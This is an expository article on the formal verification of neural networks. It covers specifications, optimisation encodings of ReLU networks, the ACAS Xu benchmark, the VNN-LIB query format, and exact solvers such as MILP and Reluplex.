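# Formal verification of neural networks by constrained optimisation and linear algebra

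## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification is the field of proving statements about everything a trained neural network can output. A test checks the network's outputs on chosen inputs, while a verifier, the program that does the proving, takes a whole region of inputs, usually infinitely many, and tries to prove that a stated property holds for all of them. The idea comes from the verification of ordinary software. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces that work to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short routine for computing factorials always stops and gives the right value.

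Turing could prove a factorial routine correct against a mathematical definition, but nobody has such a definition for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi. That is why people train networks for these tasks. Albarghouthi therefore considers a proof of full correctness unrealistic and settles for narrower properties. For example, a small change to a photograph should not change its label, and a robot's controller should not choose "right" when there is an obstacle on the right. Many of the field's standard properties come from networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions.

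### A network as a mathematical function

A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer first multiplies the incoming vector a by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of biases b, giving z = Wa + b. Such a map, linear plus a constant, is called affine. The layer then applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each entry of z, and the result is the vector a that enters the next layer. The first a is the input x, and the last layer usually skips the activation, so its z is the output f(x). *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu et al., 2019), the standard survey of the field, instead uses z for the value after activation. Training sets W and b, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a fixed function f.

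The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Without nonlinear activations, a network reduces to one affine map, however many layers it has (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*). With ReLUs, the network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into flat-sided regions and the network is a single affine map within each one. A region corresponds to one pattern of ReLUs being on (positive) or off (zero).

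### Why good test results leave the worst case open

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that changes too small to see could alter a network's prediction.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model with no hidden layers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s by the sign of one affine score, w·x + b. It misclassified 1.6% of the images. They then changed every pixel's value by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction pushed the score towards the wrong digit. The error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read the altered images easily.

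Suppose the n weights have average size m. Moving each pixel by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn, which is 196m for these 784-pixel images with ε = 0.25. If each pixel instead moves up or down independently with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. For weights of similar size, the typical shift is then about εm√n, or 7m, roughly 1/28 of the worst case. Testing more random samples does not help much, because the worst direction is one of 2^784 combinations of signs.

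Deep networks have the same weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph by shifting each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights very probably have adversarial examples close to a given input, and that a single step of gradient descent finds one. These networks have seen no data, so the weakness can arise without bad training data. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and a smooth activation function, so it does not cover ReLU.

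### The question and its three possible answers

Verification checks a claim about every input in a region, rather than average performance on a test set. The claim is that f(x) lies in Y for all x in X, where f is the network, X is the input region and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. The pair (X, Y) is called the specification. For a classifier's robustness around an image x0, X is the set of images whose pixels each lie within a perturbation radius ε of the corresponding pixels in x0, and Y is the set of outputs in which the correct label has the highest score.

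A verifier can give three answers. "Proved" means that the property holds for every x in X. A counterexample is an x in X for which f(x) falls outside Y, and anyone can check it by running the network once. "Unknown" means that the method ran out of time or its estimates were too coarse, so the property may or may not hold. Result files often use "unsat" for proved and "sat" for a counterexample, because the usual file format describes a violation of the property, and the property holds if nothing satisfies that description.

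Two words describe how far to trust these answers. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is cheap: a program that answers "unknown" to everything has it. (In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* the same two words also describe encodings of a network as formulas. A sound encoding misses no behaviour of the network, and a complete one adds none.)

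Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete, meaning that their proofs hold but they may fail to prove a true property. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) describes them as scalable to larger models and fast enough to run during training. One example is SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry in the field's annual competition. It searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds on the output, and returns "unknown" if neither step settles the problem. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 544 of them by proof. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds a search over cases, settled 3,164. Because the field takes soundness seriously, the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, while a correct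 answer earns 10 and "unknown" earns none.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2), with x1 and x2 both in [-1, 1].

The property to verify is that y is at most 2.5. In the notation above, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 - x2. Each can be positive or negative within the input square, so the square's diagonals, z1 = 0 and z2 = 0, cut it into four triangles.

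```
(-1, 1) +-----------------+ (1, 1)
        | \  y = x1+x2  / |
        |   \         /   |
        |     \     /     |
        | y=0    X  y=2x1 |
        |     /     \     |
        |   /         \   |
        | /  y = x1-x2  \ |
(-1,-1) +-----------------+ (1,-1)
```

| Triangle | ReLUs that are on | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | both | y = 2x1 | 2, along the edge x1 = 1 |
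| Top | first only | y = x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| Bottom | second only | y = x1 - x2 | 2, at (1, -1) |
| Left | neither | y = 0 | 0 |

The true maximum of y is therefore 2, which is 0.5 below the limit of 2.5, so the property holds. A method that can show only that y is at most 2.4 still proves the property, but one that can show only that y is at most 3 must return "unknown", even though its bound is correct.

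Finding the largest output within one triangle is a linear program (LP). In the top triangle, we maximise x1 + x2 subject to x2 ≤ 1, x1 - x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The function to maximise is the objective, the inequalities are the constraints, and the points that satisfy all of them form the feasible region, here the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (-1, 1). Points with the same objective value c lie on the line x1 + x2 = c. As c grows, the line moves up and to the right, and the last point of the triangle it touches is the corner (1, 1), where c = 2. When the region is bounded, at least one corner attains the optimum, though a whole edge may share it, as in the right-hand triangle. With thousands of variables there are too many corners to list, but algorithms such as the one Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984 solve LPs in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power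 of the problem's size.

LPs are tractable because their feasible regions are convex. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. The points on one side of a straight boundary form a convex set, and so does any overlap of convex sets, so linear constraints always define a convex region. This makes every local optimum a global one. Suppose no feasible point near p is better than p, but a better point q exists elsewhere in the region. The segment from p to q is feasible, and the linear objective improves along it at a constant rate, so points right beside p must be better than p, which contradicts the assumption.

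There is no such guarantee for the network as a whole. The triples (x1, x2, y) that it can produce include (-1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Their midpoint is (0, 0, 1), but the network's output at (0, 0) is 0, so the set of triples is not convex. A search that starts at (-0.5, 0) finds y = 0 at every neighbouring point and has no slope to follow, although y = 2 at (1, 0). Solving four LPs, one for each triangle, avoids this problem here. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n on/off patterns, so most practical verifiers rely instead on relaxations, which are easier problems that include all of the network's behaviour and some that it cannot produce.

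### Tests, attacks, statistical certificates and cryptographic proofs

If the property in the example is changed to "y is at most 1.99", it becomes false, but only on a sliver near the right-hand edge that fills about one four-hundredth of the square. A hundred random tests miss that sliver about 78% of the time, even with only two inputs. The earlier testing method put the collision-avoidance networks mentioned above through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Wong (2022), in the lecture notes *Verification*, explains that even these tests are not a proof, because the inputs vary continuously and the tests don't constrain what happens between the tested points.

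An adversarial attack is a more directed search that uses the network's gradients to steer towards a counterexample. Finding one proves the property false, but if the attack fails, the property may be true or the attack may be weak. Past results suggest that the second possibility is a serious one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how researchers with better-adapted attacks later broke ten proposed detectors of adversarial examples, then seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, then all thirteen defences in a further group.

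According to figures collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the strongest model on a public leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under a standard set of attacks. The second figure is an upper bound on the share of images that are truly safe at the tested radius. Trying to prove each image safe would give a lower bound. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) objects that averages like these carry no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. Attacks are still useful for checking verifiers, because one counterexample inside a supposedly proved region exposes an error. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a set of problems with planted counterexamples that standard attacks fail to find, revealed bugs in three established verifiers this way.

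Statistical certificates are easier to mistake for proofs because they come with theorems. In randomized smoothing, the method of *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), one adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the most frequent label. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes smoothing more generally as an operator that takes the original function and a noise distribution and returns a new function. The guarantee applies only to the new function, so someone who deploys the original network has no certificate for it. In practice, the label frequencies are also estimated from samples, which leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

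Conformal methods make a weaker claim about the unmodified network. The version in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) draws random inputs from the region, scores the resulting outputs, sorts the scores and uses one of them to set the size of a box. The box contains the output for a new random input with a chosen probability. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) warns that such a set need not be close to the full set of outputs the network can reach. In the running example, y stays below 1.96 for about 99% of inputs drawn evenly from the square, so a valid 99% certificate could set the upper bound at 1.96 and exclude the true maximum. Such a certificate may be good enough against random disturbances, but it offers little protection against an adversary, who can deliberately choose inputs from the remaining 1%.

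Cryptographic proofs of inference are different from formal verification of a network's behaviour. *Beyond Training* (2026) defines them as showing that a specific model produced a given output from specific inputs, without revealing the model's weights. A customer could use such a proof to confirm that a provider ran the promised model, but the proof would still be valid if that model misread a stop sign. These proofs are also slow to generate. In measurements reported in *zkComposer* (2026), a system called zkGPT needed 147.7 seconds to prove the origin of a 64-token response that had taken 94.55 milliseconds to generate, about 1,560 times as long.

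## Writing a safety property as an optimisation problem

A verifier can prove a property for every x in X by checking the worst case, which turns a statement about all inputs into a single optimisation problem. For example, if an output must stay below some limit, it is enough to show that an upper bound on its maximum over X is below that limit.

### From specification to constraints

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the two parts of a specification as conditions: a precondition P, which holds for inputs in X, and a postcondition Q, which holds for outputs in Y. The translation has three steps. First, P becomes a set of constraints on x. For robustness around an image x0, the radius ε gives two linear inequalities per pixel: xi ≥ x0i - ε and xi ≤ x0i + ε. A 784-pixel image needs 1,568 of them. Second, each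 layer of the network becomes a set of equations. Third, Q supplies the objective. If Q says that c·y ≤ d, where y is the output vector, c a fixed vector of weights and d a number, then the whole problem for a network with K layers is:

```
maximise    c·y
subject to  xmin ≤ x ≤ xmax                (input region)
            a(0) = x
            z(k) = W(k) a(k-1) + b(k)      for k = 1, ..., K
            a(k) = max(z(k), 0)            for k = 1, ..., K-1
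            y = z(K)
```

The property holds exactly when the optimum, p*, is at most d. For the running example, where y must be at most 2.5, the problem is:

```
maximise    a1 + a2
subject to  -1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
            z1 = x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 - x2
            a1 = max(z1, 0),  a2 = max(z2, 0)
```

Here p* = 2. Everything in both problems is linear except the equations with "max", which cause all the difficulty. Verifiers often bound p* instead of computing it exactly. Every input they try gives a lower bound, and every relaxation gives an upper bound. They can stop as soon as the upper bound is at most d or the lower bound exceeds d.

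### Margins for classifiers

For a classifier whose correct class is t, the label is safe if yt > yj for every wrong class j and every x in X. Subtracting yj from both sides gives one optimisation problem for each wrong class:

mj = minimum over x in X of (yt - yj).

The difference yt - yj is the margin over class j. The classifier is robust on X exactly when every mj is positive. Ten classes mean nine problems, and the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, mean 199. If some mj is negative, the input that attains it is an adversarial example that scores higher for class j than for the correct one. (A minimum of exactly zero is a tie, which the strict inequality counts as a failure.)

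The last layer is affine, so the margin is too, as a function of the last hidden layer's values a:

yt - yj = (Wt - Wj)·a + (bt - bj),

where Wt is the row of the final weight matrix that produces score t. One can therefore replace the final layer by one that outputs margins directly. It is worth doing this before computing any bounds. Suppose a classifier's correct score is y + 1 and its only wrong score is y, where y is the output of the running example. The margin is 1 everywhere. But the correct score ranges from 1 to 3 and the wrong one from 0 to 2, so a verifier that bounds the scores separately can conclude only that the margin is at least 1 - 2 = -1, which proves nothing.

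### Combining conditions with "and" and "or"

The margin property requires the correct class to score higher than every other class. It fails if any one of these comparisons fails, so a verifier can treat each comparison as a separate problem.

Disjunctions are harder because a counterexample must violate all the parts at the same input. In the running example, the property "a1 ≤ 1 or a2 ≤ 1" holds on the whole square, although neither part does on its own. Solving the two parts separately would not prove the property, since a1 reaches 2 at (1, 1) and a2 reaches 2 at (1, -1). If both values exceeded 1 at the same input, then x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 - x2 > 1, and adding these gives x1 > 1, which is outside the square.

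There are two standard ways to check the two parts together. One is to maximise the smaller of the two violations, min(a1 - 1, a2 - 1), and check that the result is at most zero. The minimum can be written with one more ReLU, because min(p, q) = p - ReLU(p - q). The other is to add both violations as constraints and check whether any feasible point remains.

If the input region is a union of boxes, the property must hold on every box, so each box is a separate problem. Ladner and colleagues describe the specifications in the field's annual competition as disjunctions of conjunctions that define the counterexamples. A tool can check the disjuncts one at a time, and it has proved the property once it has ruled out all of them.

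### ACAS Xu

The field's oldest benchmark is a set of 45 neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that gives horizontal steering advice. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the system's original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory of certified avionics hardware. The networks, developed as a prototype replacement for the table, take up less than 3 megabytes.

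The table has seven inputs. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine. The other five go into the selected network:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
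- the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The action with the lowest score is chosen, so the margins have the opposite sign from those of an ordinary classifier.

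Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Situation | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 |
| 2 | Same as 1 | Clear of conflict is not the worst option |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Clear of conflict is not the best option |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly | Clear of conflict is not the best option |
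| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right is best |
| 6 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict is best |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | Neither strong turn is best |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Weak left or clear of conflict is best |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advice weak right | Strong left is best |
| 10 | Intruder far away (another network and region) | Clear of conflict is best |

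Property 1 is the simplest to write out, because it limits a single score. Its three conditions are ρ ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder speed ≤ 60. The remaining input limits come from the networks' operating range, which property 7 gives in full. The benchmark files use scaled inputs, calculated by subtracting a centre from each input and dividing by a range. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* lists these constants, such as a centre of 19,791.091 and a range of 60,261 for the distance.

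| Input | Physical range | Scaled range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ | 55,947.691 to 60,760 ft | 0.6 to 0.680 |
| Direction θ | -π to π | -0.5 to 0.5 |
| Relative heading ψ | -π to π | -0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 1,145 to 1,200 ft/s | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Intruder speed | 0 to 60 ft/s | -0.5 to -0.45 |

The odd-looking distance is 0.6 in scaled units. The limit of 1,500 on the score becomes (1,500 - 7.519) / 373.950 = 3.991. The verification problem is to maximise the clear-of-conflict score over this five-dimensional box and check that the result is at most 3.991.

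Property 3 describes a more urgent situation, in which the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and almost exactly ahead:

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, -0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder speed ≥ 960.

At these speeds the gap closes in about a second. If y1 is the clear-of-conflict score and y2 to y5 are the others, the property requires at least one of y2 to y5 to be lower than y1. This is a disjunction, so a counterexample is a single x in the box where y1 ≤ y2, y1 ≤ y3, y1 ≤ y4 and y1 ≤ y5 all hold. Property 6 is a conjunction, since clear of conflict must score lower than each of the four alternatives. θ may also lie in either of two ranges, one to the left and one to the right, so the property splits into 4 × 2 = 8 separate minimisations. Property 8 fails only if one of the other three advisories scores lower than both weak left and clear of conflict, so it splits into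 three problems.

Writing the property correctly is part of verification. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, found counterexamples to property 2 on 35 of the 36 networks they tested. They judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. But the counterexample to property 8 exposed a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table, and they planned to fix it by retraining. The competition now checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Three tools settled all of them in 2026.

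### Local, global and relational properties

Local robustness is the most common property in the literature. It covers a small region around one data point, so specifying it requires a trusted label for that point but no knowledge of what the inputs mean. Katz and colleagues used it to estimate how large a safe region is. A proof for one radius covers every smaller radius, so one can find the largest safe radius by binary search. For one of their ACAS Xu points, it lay between 0.025 and 0.05. Proof time rises quickly with the radius. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for 0.1. Local proofs also don't cover inputs outside the chosen regions. Cordeiro and colleagues note that specifications often approximate the set of realistic inputs by small regions around the training data, because nobody has an exact definition of that set.

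The ten ACAS Xu properties cover whole operating ranges instead. Writing them requires knowing the domain well enough to say what the network should do across each range, and the larger region makes the proof harder. Some benchmarks use the entire state space of a control system as their input region. Such properties may not capture safety, especially when a network's output affects its next input.

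Relational properties compare several runs of a network, or runs of different networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies global robustness, which requires that whenever two inputs x and x' in an operating range differ by at most ε in each coordinate, a chosen output differs by at most δ. Both inputs are variables, so there is no fixed reference point.

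The encoding uses two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with input x'. The inequalities -ε ≤ xi - x'i ≤ ε link the two inputs, and the objective is to maximise f(x) - f(x'). Swapping x and x' covers differences in the other direction. The pair is itself an ordinary feed-forward network, but it has twice as many ReLUs, so if the original network has n ReLUs, the pair can have up to 2^(2n) on/off patterns. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

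The running example shows why a verifier must keep the two copies linked. With ε = 0.1, the true maximum of f(x) - f(x') is 0.2, reached for instance at x = (1, 0) and x' = (0.9, 0). A verifier that bounds each copy separately finds that both outputs lie between 0 and 2, so its bound on the difference is 2. If it tracks differences instead, it finds that z1 and z2 each change by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the output changes by at most 0.4, which is twice the true value but a fifth of the bound from treating the copies separately. Fukuda and colleagues build on this idea by treating the difference between the two copies of a neuron as its own quantity, which they call a relational neuron.

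Other relational properties change only the link or the objective:

- **Monotonicity** means that raising one input never lowers the output. The link is x1 ≥ x'1 with all other inputs equal, and the minimum of f(x) - f(x') must be at least zero. The running example is monotone in x1. It is not monotone in x2, because going from (0, -1) to (0, 0) lowers y from 1 to 0.
- **Equivalence** compares two different networks on the same input, for example before and after someone stores the weights at lower precision. The link is x = x', and the outputs must differ by at most δ.

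### Which properties are linear

All of these relational conditions are linear in the combined variables of the two copies. Other conditions are not:

| Condition | Linear? |
|---|---|
| Each input within ε of its original value | Yes |
| Absolute changes add up to at most ε | Yes, with one extra variable per input |
| Euclidean distance at most ε | No, quadratic but convex |
| One score exceeds another | Yes |
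| Output between limits that depend linearly on the input | Yes |
| Class probability at least 0.9 | No in general, contains exponentials |
| Physical laws of an electrical grid | No, contain products, sines and cosines |

Many classifiers convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so verifying which class wins doesn't require modelling it. Verifying the network's confidence, as in the probability row, does require modelling softmax unless there are only two classes, in which case a probability threshold reduces to a threshold on the margin.

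A common way to handle a nonlinear condition is to compute it inside the network. In a power-grid benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, one component predicts how to run the grid and a second computes how badly that prediction violates the physical constraints. The property is then linear, because it only requires the violation to stay below a tolerance, but the verifier must handle sines and cosines inside the network. Complicated input conditions can be moved into the network too. Another benchmark places an image generator in front of a digit classifier, so that a simple region of generator inputs represents realistic distortions of an image. The proof then covers only the distortions that the generator can produce.

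### VNN-LIB, the standard format for queries

Most verifiers read the network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and the specification from a separate file in a language called VNN-LIB. Since a query describes a violation, its author has to negate the property by hand. In version 2.0, the running example looks like this, apart from a line that gives the version:

```
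(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

No input satisfies all five assertions, so the correct answer is "unsat".

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input array and one output array, and it could not refer to hidden neurons. To state a relational property between copies of a network, people had to merge the copies into one ONNX file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not the one that anyone deploys, and that solvers could not share bounds between the copies. The designers of one aircraft-taxiing benchmark wanted linear limits on the output that depended on the input, and had to add a connection that carried the inputs through to the output layer. Version 1.0 also had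 no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants. It had no way to specify whether a query concerned exact real numbers or the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025. A query can now declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can name hidden layers. To check that the running example is monotone in x1, one declares a second copy and replaces the assertion about 2.5:

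```
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (< Y[0] V[0]))
```

The second input needs the same four range limits as the first. The phrase "equal-to" indicates that both declarations refer to the same model file, so the solver can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. A similar phrase, "isomorphic-to", marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining.

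Version 2.0 also requires a number type for every input and output. The type "real" explicitly allows solvers to ignore rounding, as many do anyway, while a type such as "float32" means that the query is about the arithmetic the deployed network performs. Roy and colleagues gave the language a formal semantics, which is a precise rule for turning each query into a mathematical problem, and wrote it in the proof assistant Agda to check its consistency. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version in the new format, and the extended track included monotonicity and isomorphic-network problems for ACAS Xu that exist only in that format.

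The language still has no sines, cosines, exponentials or quantifiers. A query can only test whether some input satisfies all the assertions, so it cannot express a property of the form "for every x there is some x' such that ...". Higher-level languages make ordinary properties easier to write. Vehicle, for example, lets users state "for every perturbation" directly and link the property to a dataset. This can save a lot of writing. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but filled a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB 1.0.

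## Exact encodings and why the exact problem is hard

The equations a = max(z, 0) are the only nonlinear part of the verification problem. One exact way to handle them is to rewrite each ReLU using an extra variable that must be 0 or 1, then run a general-purpose solver. The other is to build a solver that works with ReLUs directly. Both can take exponential time, and complexity theory gives good reason to think that this is true of every exact method.

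### Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable

Suppose a verifier has already proved that l ≤ z ≤ u for some neuron. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and a = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and a = 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above it, needs a binary variable δ (unrelated to the output tolerance δ of the previous section). The encoding is:

```
a ≥ 0
a ≥ z
a ≤ uδ
a ≤ z - l(1 - δ)
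δ is 0 or 1
```

The two values of δ give exactly the two halves of the ReLU. With δ = 1, the fourth line becomes a ≤ z. Combined with a ≥ z, this gives a = z, and since a ≥ 0, z ≥ 0 as well. The third line becomes a ≤ u, which already holds because z ≤ u. With δ = 0, the third line becomes a ≤ 0. Combined with a ≥ 0, this gives a = 0, and since a ≥ z, z ≤ 0. The fourth line becomes a ≤ z - l, which holds because z ≥ l.

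The whole problem is now a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the running example, z1 and z2 both lie between -2 and 2, so the program is:

```
maximise    a1 + a2
subject to  -1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1,  -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
            z1 = x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 - x2
            a1 ≥ 0,  a1 ≥ z1,  a1 ≤ 2δ1,  a1 ≤ z1 + 2(1 - δ1)
            a2 ≥ 0,  a2 ≥ z2,  a2 ≤ 2δ2,  a2 ≤ z2 + 2(1 - δ2)
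            δ1 and δ2 are each 0 or 1
```

Each of the four choices of (δ1, δ2) leaves an LP over one of the square's four triangles. The best of the four optima is 2, which proves that y is at most 2.5.

An MILP solver is designed to avoid checking every choice. It first lets every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into one LP whose optimum is an upper bound. If that bound doesn't settle the question, the solver fixes one δ to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the process for each case.

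The bounds l and u determine how loose the first LP is. Eliminating the relaxed δ from the inequalities leaves a ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l). At z = 0, where the true a is 0, the LP allows a to be as large as -ul/(u - l). This limit is 1 for bounds of -2 and 2, but 5 for bounds of -10 and 10. In the running example, the first LP gives 3 with the tight bounds and 11 with the loose ones. The final answer is 2 in both cases, but on a large network a looser start usually means many more cases to rule out. Tighter bounds can also prove a neuron stable, which removes its binary variable.

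Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) built a verifier around this observation in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. The verifier first bounds each neuron by interval arithmetic, which adds the smallest possible values of all the terms to get a lower bound and the largest to get an upper bound. It solves LPs to tighten these bounds only if the sign of z is still undetermined.

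Their measurements show how much the bounds affect running time. On a handwritten-digit classifier trained for robustness, with ε = 0.1, the verifier took an average of 3.52 seconds per image, of which only 0.08 seconds were spent solving the MILP. Skipping interval arithmetic and going straight to LPs raised the average to 7.77 seconds. Computing bounds valid for all images, instead of just the small region around one image, raised it to 57.96 seconds and increased the average search from about 2 cases to 650.

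### Reluplex and the first exact verifiers

The earliest attempts at exact verification handled very small networks. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella studied networks with sigmoid activations, which are smooth S-shaped curves. They replaced each curve with straight pieces and ran an SMT solver, a program that combines a search over true/false choices with reasoning about arithmetic. If the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they refined the pieces and tried again. Katz and colleagues report that this method worked for at most 20 hidden neurons.

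The Reluplex solver extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and a table of equations that link the variables. When a value falls outside its limits, simplex moves it back and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. Reluplex treats the z and a of each neuron as separate variables and temporarily allows a to differ from max(z, 0). Once all the limits hold, it picks a neuron where they still differ and changes either z or a so that a equals max(z, 0).

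Suppose we ask Reluplex whether y can reach 1 in the running example. One possible run is:

1. All variables start at 0. Since y is too small, the solver raises a1 to 1, which makes y = 1.
2. Now a1 is 1 but z1 is 0. The solver raises z1 to 1 by raising x1 to 1.
3. That change also makes z2 = 1, while a2 is still 0. The solver raises a2 to 1, so y becomes 2.

Every equation, limit and ReLU constraint now holds, and the input (1, 0) gives an output of at least 1. The solver found this input without trying any on/off patterns.

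A proof usually takes more work, because when there is no counterexample the repairs could go on forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron and, when the count reaches five, splits the problem into one case where z is at most 0 and another where z is at least 0. To prove that y never exceeds 2.5, it would keep splitting until every remaining case was a linear program with no solution. It also derives tighter bounds along the way, which can settle which case applies to other neurons without a split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest.

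They first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours. All eight had a solution to find. Two SMT solvers found none, two others found two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, found three. Reluplex found all eight, none taking longer than 93 seconds. The ten safety properties took much longer:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total hours, without time-outs |
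|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2 | 36 | 35 counterexamples, 1 proved | 23.0 |
| 3 | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7 | 1 | Timed out | - |
| 8 | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9 | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10 | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

These times are now only of historical interest, because several current tools solve the entire benchmark. Even in 2017, the search was far from exhaustive. It used 548,496 splits on property 6, while 300 ReLUs have 2^300 on/off patterns, or about 10^90.

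Two other exact verifiers appeared in the same year. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, combined a linear approximation of the whole network with a SAT solver (a program for true/false problems) that chose whether each neuron was on or off. For ReLUs, letting δ range between 0 and 1 gives the same approximation. Ehlers found the method "quite fragile" and prone to time-outs on difficult properties, including some for a handwritten-digit network.

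The MILP verifier by Tjeng and colleagues scaled furthest, handling networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. It was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that fools a classifier. For one digit classifier and ε = 0.1, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved all the others robust, which gave the first exact figure of its kind for this dataset. In the earlier comparison by Katz and colleagues, Gurobi had timed out whenever it needed to split cases. Much of the improvement seems to have come from preparing the problem better rather than from a new kind of solver.

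### Getting by with fewer binary variables

All of these methods make one binary choice for each unstable neuron. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) showed in *SART* that some of these choices are unnecessary in the last hidden layer. They write the ReLU as (z + |z|)/2. Minimising a sum of absolute values with positive coefficients has long been known to be a linear program, so only the terms with negative coefficients require binary variables.

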